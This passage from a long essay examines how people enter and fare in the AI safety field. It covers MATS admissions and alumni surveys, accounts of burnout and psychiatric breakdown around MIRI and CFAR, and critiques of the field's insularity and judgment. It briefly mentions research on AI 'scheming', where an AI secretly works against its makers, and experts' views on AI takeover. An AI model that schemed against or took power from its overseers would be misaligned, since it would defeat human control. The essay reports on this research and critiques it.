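The evidence is weaker than it looks, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. Applicants with poor coding scores usually needed other strengths to get in, so the weaker coders among those admitted will tend to be better at other things. This can make coding look useless even if it helps. It could also explain why, in every round, fellows with higher coding scores got slightly lower marks from mentors for commitment to the mission. MATS may have admitted the weaker programmers for how much they cared about human extinction,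 so the marks don't show that good programmers in general care less. To find out how useful the test is, MATS would have to admit some people regardless of their scores.

MATS thinks it can identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, but admits that ranking those in the top fifth is largely guesswork. The imagined fellow of 2026 was therefore right to assume that somebody nearly as good would take his place if he dropped out. Applicants rejected near the cutoff also learn very little about themselves from the decision.

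The score also isn't meant to measure everything the field needs. Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, though applicants could choose more than one. This fits Clay's complaint that the entrance is built for researchers. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, policy and governance applicants were graded on analytical communication instead of technical execution, but research skills still counted. Skill at running an office or calming an angry official would have to be counted under soft skills.

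People can still get in without machine-learning credentials. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got into a group run by OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their résumé when they applied. For the next round, MATS had empirical applicants take standardized tests of technical implementation and research taste (a sense for which questions are worth pursuing). These tests at least give people a chance to show ability that their work history doesn't.

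The value of technical execution may be changing. Hiring managers increasingly want researchers who can work with little supervision, and recent progress in AI seems to be shifting demand further towards experienced people. If AI agents can write the code and run the experiments, a newcomer who is good mainly at those tasks has less to offer, and choosing the right experiment and noticing misleading results become a larger part of the job. The zero weight on machine-learning engineering doesn't prove that this change has happened, because that grade overlaps with the grades for software and mathematics.

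### Marks for the right opinions

To tell whether applicants were in the field for the right reasons, MATS asked them to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows that mentors ranked 3.8% of the applicants who scored in the lowest fifth and 15.1% of those who scored in the highest. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in made almost no difference to whether mentors ranked them.

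MATS considers the question an effective screen that takes little effort to use. The question helps if people who have thought hard about AI risk both agree more with the reference ordering and do better research, which may well be true. But it measures agreement, and an applicant can learn the expected order from an introductory course without caring about it. It also counts against applicants who have worked through the arguments and reached an unusual conclusion. Yudkowsky in 2001, when he thought the great danger was delay, would presumably have done badly. A programme that wants independent thinkers might learn more by asking applicants to defend whatever order they chose.

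One participant tried a different measure, polling fellows from an earlier round about Yudkowsky's new book. A significant minority seemed to have preordered it. Buying a book is a slightly better sign of interest than ticking a box, but many people who worry about AI don't buy books, and some buyers don't read them.

### Where fellows go afterwards

In 2024, MATS surveyed everyone who had taken part in its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were still working on AI alignment or control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if its aims are bad), 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent alignment researchers.

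The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply had stayed in the field, to about 90%, if all of them had. People who have left are probably less keen to fill in a survey about their old fellowship, so 78% is more likely too high than too low.

The answers also depend on how people describe their own work. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on making AI more capable. MATS later corrected its write-up to list three such people, two of whom had replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. One of these two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining", and someone else in the same job might have ticked the box for alignment.

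MATS also asked about stipends, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without one. This is some of the best evidence on motive in any of these surveys, because it separates interest in the work from interest in the pay. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents had already received the money and mostly enjoyed the programme.

One former fellow praised MATS for allaying "insecurity and maladaptive urgency", which they thought common among newcomers. Another expected to work harder and aim more of their big decisions at AI safety because they now belonged to the community. A third most valued quickly absorbing how experienced researchers see the world. This is an efficient way to learn, but it can also lead people to adopt their mentors' opinions without testing them.

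In 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and got 123 replies. They chose whether to answer, and MATS itself warns that the results favour the engaged and successful. It asked what the programme had done for them:

| What MATS gave them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
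| Something else | 6 |

More people named skill than any other single benefit, although the accompanying summary puts connections and résumés at the top of the list and skill lower down. That order makes more sense if you group the résumé, the connections and the reference, which all help somebody get hired without making them better at the work. Together, these three got 75 mentions.

The same survey has a "frontier lab" column, which according to MATS's notes is based on what people reported about their current employer. In the most recent group, of 18 people, 100% are counted under "frontier lab" and 94% under AI safety organisations, so nearly everyone is counted under both. MATS doesn't explain in the notes which employers count as frontier labs or why the two categories overlap so much, so the column isn't a reliable guide to how many fellows went to work at labs.

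For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. Only 6.9% of people from MATS went on to another fellowship, compared with 20.2% from ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge.

Clay found it inefficient that so many people repeat a stage meant to lead straight to a job. A grantmaker might reply that some people need six months of training instead of three, and a reader said much the same. Both views could be right about different people, and a LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether somebody repeated the stage because they wanted more training or because they couldn't find work.

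Clay also estimated that about 80% of the people in his dataset were still working in AI safety. He had no formal definition and judged by eye, with some help from AI tools, and he asked readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. MATS gave the same figure in its advertisement for autumn 2026, stating that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. This gives Clay's estimate only limited support, because a third of his profiles came from MATS. His dataset may also undercount people who left the field, since they have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. When a reader asked how many had gone to the companies creating the risk, Clay estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

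Even if the 80% figure was accurate for past fellows, it may not hold for fellows in 2026. The first four MATS programmes had roughly 160 participants in total. By one estimate from spring 2026, based on unpublished research, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year, about twice as many as the whole workforce McAleese counted the year before. Unless McAleese missed most of the field, or it is growing much faster than he thought, many of these fellows won't find a job in it soon. Some will go back to a doctorate, take another fellowship or live on grants, and a survey could still count them as having stayed in the field.

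None of these figures separates a fellowship's effect from the kind of people it admits, many of whom would probably have worked in AI safety anyway. MATS could follow the 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026 and the last people it admitted, and compare where they end up after a few years. The two groups should be very similar if the ranking near the cutoff really is mostly guesswork. They would be small, and some people on the waiting list will have found a place elsewhere, but the comparison would still come closer to measuring the programme's effect than another survey of its alumni.

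## First-person accounts of motive and strain

Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalist community in its early days. He moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which was meant to attract talented young people. On mornings when he was tired, he told himself that the whole future of the universe "depends on me getting out of bed" and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

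Blume told this story to Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025). He remembered his mood improving a lot during that period, though he also thought nobody could live like that forever. For him, the heroic story turned a vast problem into a small chore he could do before breakfast. But the house also gave him company and practical help, and it's hard to know how much he would have managed with those alone.

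Another man spent several years helping to recruit people for a secret research programme, although he knew almost nothing about the research and couldn't have judged its quality. After the release of ChatGPT, he explained that he had known enough philosophy to be very impressed by Yudkowsky's, and had been ready to believe a heroic story about saving the world. He still thought the people who offered him that story had been sincere. His part in it was an odd sort of heroism, since he mostly took his cues from Salamon.

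Some people found the ethic calming. In the 2014 discussion of the nurse's post, one reader said thinking about anxiety had turned him against heroic responsibility. Another replied that anxiety had led him to the opposite conclusion. He had given up Hermione's kind of responsibility at about her age, because trusting institutions to solve problems had constantly disappointed him. Once he stopped expecting them to work, he could treat them as one more source of help. He also considered it irresponsible to take on too much, a rule Harry never mentions.

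### What Taylor described

When Jessica Taylor finished her master's degree at Stanford, Google offered her a job in machine learning and MIRI offered her a lower-paid one in alignment. She chose MIRI in 2015. According to Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she thought the problem was more important than anything she would do at Google, and she liked the people, who cared about getting abstract questions right. The research felt like a continuation of their conversations, and she did some of her best work there.

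Turning down money is stronger evidence of motive than saying in a survey that you would have worked for free, but it doesn't show whether you wanted to save the world or to talk to interesting people about decision theory.

As time went on, Taylor noticed more and more ways in which other people weren't up to solving alignment, and she came to feel that it was "uniquely my job to solve the problem". In early 2017, the belief spread among the people around her that human-level AI might be only 5 to 15 years away. MIRI became very secretive. Researchers weren't supposed to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone had to admit to having a secret project. When Taylor wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her on the grounds that a serious public conversation might make it arrive sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she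 doubted the short estimates, she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. (She later added that Yudkowsky himself would reject this argument.)

In October 2017 Taylor had what she calls a psychotic break. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for several days she stayed still because she feared moving would hurt the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. She asks whether this should surprise anyone, since people had encouraged her for more than a year to take seriously the possibility that a blog post could destroy the world, and she ended up believing that her own thoughts could.

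Taylor didn't claim that MIRI was worse than other employers. She thought ordinary companies often damage people's mental health, and she didn't recall absurdly full calendars at MIRI. She didn't regret going there instead of to Google or a university.

In a later discussion, Taylor argued that taking heroic responsibility literally leads to this kind of belief. Someone responsible for everything bad that happens is responsible for more harm than any dictator, so they start to think of themselves in terms of God or Satan. Another participant tried to reconstruct the reasoning. If you treat every event as something you might have influenced, every bad event is partly your fault because you didn't prevent it, and under the rule against excuses, you can't reply that you couldn't have known. He thought that treating events this way was also useful for finding solutions that other people miss.

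A defender of the ethic answered that you can take on a problem without having caused it. When heavy rain in Berkeley threatened his organisation's building, somebody stepped forward to prevent water damage, and presumably nobody on the team thought that person had caused the problem. The distinction is sensible, but it is probably easier to keep in mind when the task is protecting a building and you can see when you've finished.

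### Disputed causes

Soares replied to Taylor's account that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. She had written that he often spoke of a plan "we" must carry out, in which a limited AI would design the technology for copying a human mind into a computer. He said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, and that he had never had much confidence in it. He also thought she might have taken "we" to mean MIRI when he meant humanity, and recalled trying to clear this up with her then. Because Taylor already felt that the job was uniquely hers, she could easily have heard the narrower meaning.

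Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known writers, offered a different explanation in the discussion under Taylor's account. He blamed a circle around a man who had once run MIRI. He said this circle taught people to distrust MIRI and the rest of society, encouraged them to take psychedelic drugs, and discouraged them from seeing psychiatrists, though he admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. He added an update after speaking to the man, who disagreed with him. They agreed that there had been several related breakdowns around 2017 in one part of the community, but Alexander now accepted that the man might not have been a central member of that group. He still suspected that the man's ideas had spread from person to person and done harm.

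Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* in December 2021. Before she talked much with this man, she had taken psychedelics and already thought that people around her were acting harmfully. When she fell ill, friends who were in touch with him sent her to hospital, which seems to contradict the claim that the circle kept people away from psychiatry. Two others who had broken down and knew him well also said he wasn't the main cause. She pointed instead to her work at MIRI, where she was expected to think about AI strategy, including scenarios in which an AI tortures enormous numbers of people. She saw her delusion of having created hell as a natural extension of that thinking.

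LessWrong's readers seem to have found Alexander more convincing. Taylor reported that her original post scored above 200 before he commented. By December, its score had fallen to 61, and his comment's score was 382. These scores don't establish what made somebody ill, and many readers had presumably voted before his update appeared.

Nobody in these exchanges disputes that Taylor broke down and went to hospital, or that MIRI kept much of its research secret. Even a commenter defending MIRI pointed out that it had said almost nothing in public for four years. All explanations of what caused the breakdown are inferences, including Taylor's own, which she offered as a "highly-uncertain guess". In the autumn of 2017, she was losing sleep, taking drugs, quarrelling with colleagues, working in secrecy and thinking about the end of the world. Any of these might have contributed, but one person's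 history isn't enough to tell which did.

It isn't clear how many people had breakdowns. Taylor counted at least three other psychiatric hospitalizations in the circle around MIRI and CFAR (the Center for Applied Rationality). Someone with inside knowledge of CFAR couldn't identify the cases that another commenter had counted. It is also hard to tell whether three or four is a lot, because the circle had no membership list to show its size. Experiences varied widely too. An anonymous writer described CFAR's staff as cut off from outsiders, but another person who had been there said his outside friendships had grown stronger in those years.

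### Ten people from difficult groups

Brennan's essay makes a wider comparison, based on interviews with ten people connected with groups in or near the rationalist community, some of which had done serious harm. One was Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology and ended with factions performing occult rituals against one another. Another was the Zizians, a small group linked to six violent deaths. Brennan was close to some of the interviewees, who included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. These ties probably made people more candid, but they are also a reason to want a stranger to repeat the interviews.

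Most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the main problem, and that isolation and controlling leaders made it worse. The community admires people who act on the full implications of an idea and who break ordinary rules to get things done. These habits are dangerous when the idea is false, and even more so when someone took it from a person who only seemed to have thought about it a lot.

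The heroic story also made small actions seem enormously important. Someone familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that it was empowering to feel that every action had great meaning, but also "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person". If you believe that your procrastination is keeping you from preventing human extinction, you will try almost anything to cure it. Brennan thought this was why some people spent years in painful conversations about their own minds.

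The most revealing question was about daily life. People from the harmful groups remembered tense conversations, up to ten hours long, about things like whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down your comrades. People from groups that turned out well, such as Benton House, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job, and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Within Leverage, too, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, worked better than those that spent their days analysing one another.

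Brennan concluded that groups stay healthier when their work can visibly succeed or fail. This seems plausible, and the comparison within Leverage is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated groups. However, causation could run the other way, because people who get on well have more energy for practical work, and a group in trouble has more to talk about. The more troubled members might also have chosen the psychological teams.

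The same group could help one member and harm another. A man who had been stuck in a dead-end job for years joined a Burning Man camp that Brennan counts among the harmful groups. The camp's leader put him in charge of construction. He worked sixteen-hour days leading a team of about a dozen, and was proud to discover that he was good at it.

One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, and that their crimes just attract more interest because they have a philosophical justification. Ten interviews about groups that Brennan chose for their troubles can't rule this out. Brennan also called the account of the Zizians speculative, because the group has no former members to describe it.

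### Keeping the aim without the guilt

Soares wrote a series of essays called "Replacing Guilt" for the many people in the community who wanted to keep working on AI risk without hurting themselves. He kept the standard that Yudkowsky had set in 2008, which was in effect Harry's demand for results. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) quotes a passage according to which only what actually happens will count in the end. Soares drew a gentler conclusion from this: once you have learned what you can from a mistake, feeling guilty about it does nothing for the future, so you should take the best action open to you now.

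"Pain is not the unit of Effort", a 2020 LessWrong essay, criticizes a related mistake that its author had noticed in people around him, which was judging how hard they were trying by how much they suffered. People who do this are tempted to choose a painful method over a pleasant one that works better, because the pain feels like proof of commitment. He suggested that if something hurts, you are probably doing it wrong. That is too strong as a general rule, since plenty of useful work is unpleasant, but it is helpful for someone who feels guilty about getting enough sleep.

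Other writers changed the standard for success. In essays written in parallel, Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba described ways to be all right while expecting disaster. Sabien defined victory as having done the best you could with what you had, so that even the end of the world couldn't damage your sense of who you are. This advice is kind, but it is close to what Yudkowsky had criticized in "Trying to Try". By 2022, Yudkowsky himself was telling readers, partly in jest, not to set their hearts on survival but to aim to die with dignity, which they could achieve.

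Salamon, who had once warned that timidity could destroy the world, also distinguished emergencies where it makes sense to work to exhaustion from those that last for years. She thought AI was the second kind for most people, and that they would help more by working at a pace they could sustain.

Scammell and DivineMango gathered these essays and many more in April 2022, and expanded the collection a year later after large advances in AI. They included Yudkowsky's writing on heroic responsibility as possible help for people who felt helpless, but warned that readers who already felt overburdened might "crumble" under more pressure. That warning is practical, provided readers can tell which group they are in. They also wrote that "Replacing Guilt" had helped many people, which may well be true, but nobody seems to have tested whether its readers feel or work better afterwards. The size of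 the collection at least suggests that the strain was common enough for many people to write about it.

### Strain in a salaried field

People who enter through the professional route get some of what Blume got from Benton House, including colleagues who share their worries. A university organiser who spent the summer of 2026 in a residency at Constellation, a workspace used by many AI safety organisations, found that being around such people made an unusual career less lonely. The former MATS fellow who was grateful to lose his "maladaptive urgency" had felt similar relief.

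The organiser also saw a fair amount of burnout. One resident arrived well connected and nearly certain about making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Workload didn't seem to be the only cause. In the Bay Area, someone in AI safety may discuss the subject at lunch, go home to housemates who work on AI, and hear about it again at a party. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even without the longest hours because it is hard to stop when your work might reduce the risk of human extinction.

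A person can have a salary, a manager and a fixed job description and still feel they have to justify resting. An employer can send staff home at six but can't easily convince them that the problem can wait until morning.

A 2026 survey fits these impressions. Of about 80 people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents chose to take part, and people who are struggling may be more likely to do so. The survey also covered more than AI safety and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether young doctors or lawyers would give similar answers.

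Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. Professional programmes give newcomers a definite task and someone to check it, which is the kind of outside test Brennan recommends. But they can also bring work and housing closer together, as MATS does by housing its fellows, so people who lose their place in a programme may lose their home and circle of friends as well as their income.

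Uncertain employment is another source of strain. Brennan describes people who believe AI may soon kill everyone but can't get a job preventing it, and who are either repeatedly rejected or drift "from small grant to small grant". One commentator compared the early AI safety workforce to early-career academia, where people move between short contracts and many eventually leave. Mid-career newcomers have less patience for this and more to lose, since they may have a spouse, children, a good reputation in another field and a city they like.

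They can also recognise bad management when they see it. Several residents at Constellation were surprised that senior people left expectations unclear or forgot tasks that weren't urgent. The organiser wondered whether a field built around emergencies rewards people who are brilliant in a crisis and unreliable on an ordinary Tuesday. (The organiser offered this as a guess, and two months in an intense workplace can't confirm it.)

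Field-building statistics mostly miss these problems. A programme that counts only placements will record a success when someone finishes a fellowship and takes a job, even if they leave in misery six months later. Keeping an experienced researcher for five years is worth a lot more than such a placement but is harder to show in an annual report.

### Pay and calling in other work

Research outside AI safety gives some idea of how a salary might affect motivation. In 1999 the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments on rewards. In a typical experiment, people worked on an interesting puzzle, some of them for a promised reward. The experimenters then gave everyone free time and measured how long each person chose to continue with the puzzle.

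People who had expected a reward for doing the task carried on with it for less time than unrewarded people. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so if the times follow a bell curve, the average rewarded person stopped sooner than about 66% of the unrewarded ones. Praise made people carry on longer, by about a third of a standard deviation. Unexpected rewards did not shorten the time. Other psychologists disputed how general the finding was.

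These were mostly short experiments with children or students who didn't need the money to pay rent, so they don't show that stipends make AI safety researchers care less. Someone can do a puzzle without being offered a small prize, but a researcher without a salary usually has to spend the day doing something else. The finding may apply better to bonuses or prizes for particular results, since people who expect them might lose interest in questions that don't pay. The effect of praise might matter more in a field where newcomers badly want the approval of a few senior people.

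The zookeepers in a 2009 study by Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson come closer to the heroic ethic. The study drew on interviews with American zookeepers and a survey of keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Many keepers felt they were born to look after animals. Those with a strong sense of calling found more meaning in their work, identified with it more closely, and were more inclined to see it as a moral duty. They were also more willing to give up pay, comfort and free time for it, and they held their zoos to a higher standard.

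That last result is encouraging for anyone who hopes committed staff will object when an employer behaves badly. The willingness to sacrifice is less encouraging, because a manager can exploit people who will do the work under any conditions.

Both results probably carry over in part. Someone who feels called to prevent extinction has at least as strong a reason to skip a holiday as someone who feels called to look after elephants. But the survey shows only that calling and sacrifice are correlated, and people who have already given up a lot may come to describe their work as a calling to make sense of the sacrifice. Zookeepers are also poorly paid, while some alignment researchers have very high salaries. For those researchers, the sacrifice would have to be mostly time, health or friendships. Alignment researchers may also work for ten years without learning whether they helped, whereas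 zookeepers can see each day that the animals have eaten.

### Who writes an account

People choose whether to write personal accounts, so a small minority can supply most of the testimony. Suppose 1,000 people have passed through the field. Fifty were badly hurt by it, another fifty gladly devoted their lives to it, and the other 900 had a job they mostly liked. If one in ten of the first two groups writes an essay, and one in 200 of the rest, the first two groups will produce ten essays and everyone else four or five. About 69% of the essays will come from 10% of the people.

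The proportions are unknown, and some of the people who were hurt most will stay silent. Taylor waited four years, partly out of fear, and wrote only after readers had welcomed a former member's account of Leverage. Fellows still looking for work have good reason not to complain about a mentor whose reference they need. People who were content in AI safety and left for ordinary reasons, such as to live nearer their parents, also rarely write about it.

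Later events also change how people remember. Blume recovered and found a career, so he can tell a cheerful story about his mornings at Benton House. He might tell it differently if he had remained unemployed.

The organiser from Constellation planned to interview about twenty people in the autumn of 2026, starting with AI safety workers and then, where possible, their relatives, partners, old friends and former colleagues. This second group knew the workers before they entered the field and may have noticed changes that the workers missed. Most of the group would never post on LessWrong. The organiser expected to find that the work strained relationships, but was prepared to reconsider if the first ten interviews suggested that the relationships were mostly fine.

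## Interviews and insider histories on independent judgment

Shazeda Ahmed came to AI safety as an outsider, and outsiders may notice habits that members of a community take for granted. She wrote her doctoral dissertation on how the Chinese state and private companies built the country's social credit system. Later she and several colleagues studied the people who worry about advanced AI. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they call these people an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge.

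Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four ways this community recruits people and develops its ideas: career advice and forums that bring newcomers in online, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student interested in ethics. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she realises that the community that influenced her own decisions also increasingly shapes what companies, universities and governments think about AI.

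The study bears on how much weight agreement deserves. If a forecaster, a career adviser and a prize judge all took a conclusion from the same forum, a newcomer who hears it from each of them has only one independent confirmation. A belief isn't false because it spread through a close community, since chemistry students also learn from people who know one another. The paper traces how beliefs spread but doesn't test whether the people who adopted them can defend them.

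According to the notes for a podcast episode, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed also makes the stronger claim that the community is sustained by an urgency it keeps recreating, and that much of this urgency comes from American fears that China will build human-level AI first. Such a spiral could begin with a five-year forecast, which might persuade students to drop slower plans and look for projects that will produce results within five years. Once many people in the field have rearranged their lives around a date, they may find later dates hard to take seriously.

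Members answer that they hurry because the technology moves fast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Some historical evidence supports them. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that in 2019 his colleague Jan Leike gave the safety team a talk arguing that human-level AI might be about six years away. Almost nobody else at DeepMind agreed, so Leike can't have absorbed the idea from his colleagues. Ngo thinks Leike was wrong about the date but right that progress would be faster than nearly everyone expected. Ahmed's claim fits a student who hears the same forecast in 2026 from every speaker on her course better than it fits Leike.

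### Seventeen interviews

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. He asked them when they expected human-level AI, how it might go wrong, what the field should do, and whether it had made any big mistakes. He asked them to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to other people's opinions.

As McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports, the experts disagreed more than he had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which an AI with the wrong aims takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. (The numbers don't add up to 17 because he didn't raise every topic with everybody.)

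They had no consensus on the field's mistakes either. "Not enough independent thought" was one of seven common themes. Other criticisms were that the field relied too much on theory, was too insular, put people off with weird or extreme views, and had long ignored policy. Some criticized it for encouraging a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and some for calling for an unhelpful pause in AI development.

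These answers are mildly reassuring about independent judgment among senior people, since a field dominated by one opinion shouldn't produce them. But McLean chose his interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion and told them not to defer, so he probably heard more disagreement than a visitor would in casual conversation. He interviewed nobody from MIRI because none of the staff he approached were available. Everyone he interviewed already accepted, at least somewhat, that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so the interviews leave out the largest disagreement someone could have with the field.

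Seniority is another problem, because seventeen experienced people can all think for themselves while hundreds of newcomers adopt the views of whichever one they met first. It would also help to know whom the critics had in mind, since people who complain about a lack of independent thought usually mean other people.

### Friends, funders and colleagues

The complaint about insularity is easier to check, because outsiders can trace where people work and who pays them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often work with, live with and date one another. One of its examples is METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. It started inside the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano went on to lead safety work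 at the American government's centre for AI standards, and he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges.

The worry about these links is that some ideas go unchallenged. The links don't show that anyone's judgment is bad, and Transformer's sources said that people generally handle such conflicts in good faith. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for studying the inner workings of AI models is misguided, and blames it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Other researchers have criticized studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its makers, and pointed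 out that a small group of overlapping authors writes most of these papers. They argued that members of a close community who sincerely fear rogue AI may see scheming too readily, just as people who studied language in apes fifty years ago read too much into what the apes did.

Insiders defend the closeness mainly by saying it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take somebody he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. That surely saves him time, but somebody already in his circle is also less likely to tell him that the whole circle has made a mistake. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once collected the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at the usual conferences. One was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

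A former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous, told Transformer about a more direct kind of control inside the company, where many policy, communications and legal staff read papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most of their comments were about how a paper would look, and few were about whether it was right. This shaped the projects people took on, he said, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company won't clear. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that this would be harder now.

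Two of Transformer's sources, Krueger and Adam Gleave, had also been among McLean's 17 interviewees, so the two pieces are not fully independent. Gleave also founded FAR.AI, which published McLean's interviews.

### Ngo's history of the field

Ngo, another of McLean's interviewees, has since made the most detailed case that insiders' judgment went wrong. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, where, according to Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, he worked on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. By 2026 he was an independent researcher. He argued that alignment researchers had done a lot to speed up the technology they feared, and that the way they reasoned about their own influence had made this easy.

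Their stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. But most useful research helps with both, so a researcher choosing a project had to ask how the world would go with and without it. Nobody can observe the world without it, and there are always many possible futures to choose from. Ngo thought that people who want a particular job, or badly want to feel important, tend to dwell on the futures in which taking the job helps.

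One of Ngo's examples is the "overhang" argument. Suppose that researchers find a way to build a powerful AI while plenty of computing power is unused. They could then scale it up very suddenly, which would be dangerous. Some people concluded that it was safer to make progress early, so that there would be less slack to use up later. The argument has some merit, but people made it about algorithms, investment and public awareness of what AI could do, each time assuming that something else would still hold progress back. Ngo compared this to looking for a bottleneck in whatever gap remained, since the limiting factor was always something that no safety researcher had yet decided to speed up. It is simpler to expect that work done sooner lets people do more work later.

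Ngo saw the same looseness in what counted as alignment research. In 2021 the OpenAI researcher John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman explaining that this was an alignment project because, roughly, a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several people who cared about safety joined the project. By Ngo's account, ChatGPT later inherited much of its code. Schulman's description may well have been sincere, and it was persuasive because a more honest chatbot is a reasonable thing to want.

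Ngo thinks bad arguments were rarely defeated by criticism, because people were extremely afraid of publicly criticizing anyone powerful and because the community's norms required them to assume good faith. He singles out Christiano, whose ideas had the most influence on the field at the time. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed OpenAI's push to build larger language models while he worked there, but Ngo could find no public criticism of the company by him from those years. People who admired Christiano's thinking therefore took his presence at OpenAI as a point in the company's favour.

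Ngo says that he and most of the other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better, and what he reports about himself is the most useful part of the history. Money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined. While writing, he went back to an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies and was horrified to find that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

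Ngo also recalls that in 2022 or 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in front of him that faster progress on algorithms would be good for safety because it would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo didn't question this, and now thinks he flinched away from the possibility that he couldn't take it at face value. He changed his mind when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power that the argument treated as a danger.

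Admissions like these are more believable than accusations because they don't flatter the person making them. But they rely on memory, and Ngo made them after rejecting the strategy he once supported. He is less convincing when he infers other people's motives from the weakness of their arguments, because people often sincerely believe weak arguments. He had also cited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, as unwilling to hold back a paper that sped up the field, but he retracted this after seeing more evidence.

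His conclusion is also narrower than his tone suggests. He is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't have great power, but he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He thinks alignment researchers are worth criticizing because he considers them more earnest about their effect on the world than any other community of their size.

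### Replies to Ngo

Wei Dai, whose doubts about security proofs Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, objected that an earlier instalment of Ngo's history gave too much weight to power and incentives and too little to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy. His example was MIRI's plan to have a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, build a self-improving AI. The people behind it had little money, few admirers outside their own circle and no employer to please, but Dai still counted the plan among the field's worst strategic errors.

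Ngo asked whether MIRI had really still intended this in 2016. Dai pointed to statements of the plan from around 2013 and said he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also said that Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, had told him at some point after 2016 that it was recruiting for a serious attempt at human-level AI. This evidence isn't conclusive, since it rests on an old conversation and the lack of a clear retraction. Ngo mainly defended the plan on the grounds that MIRI meant to understand the theory before building anything, so nobody would get hurt if the theory never came.

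That is a real difference from spending billions on systems that nobody understands. But the plan was harmless only while it was failing. If the team had wrongly concluded that it had solved the theory, it would have gone on to the dangerous step, and its members had strong reasons to want to believe they had succeeded. Dai's example is strong evidence against the idea that people judge well as long as nobody pays them. MIRI's founders trusted their own reasoning too much, while Ngo accuses lab researchers of trusting other people's too readily, so a remedy for one error could make the other worse.

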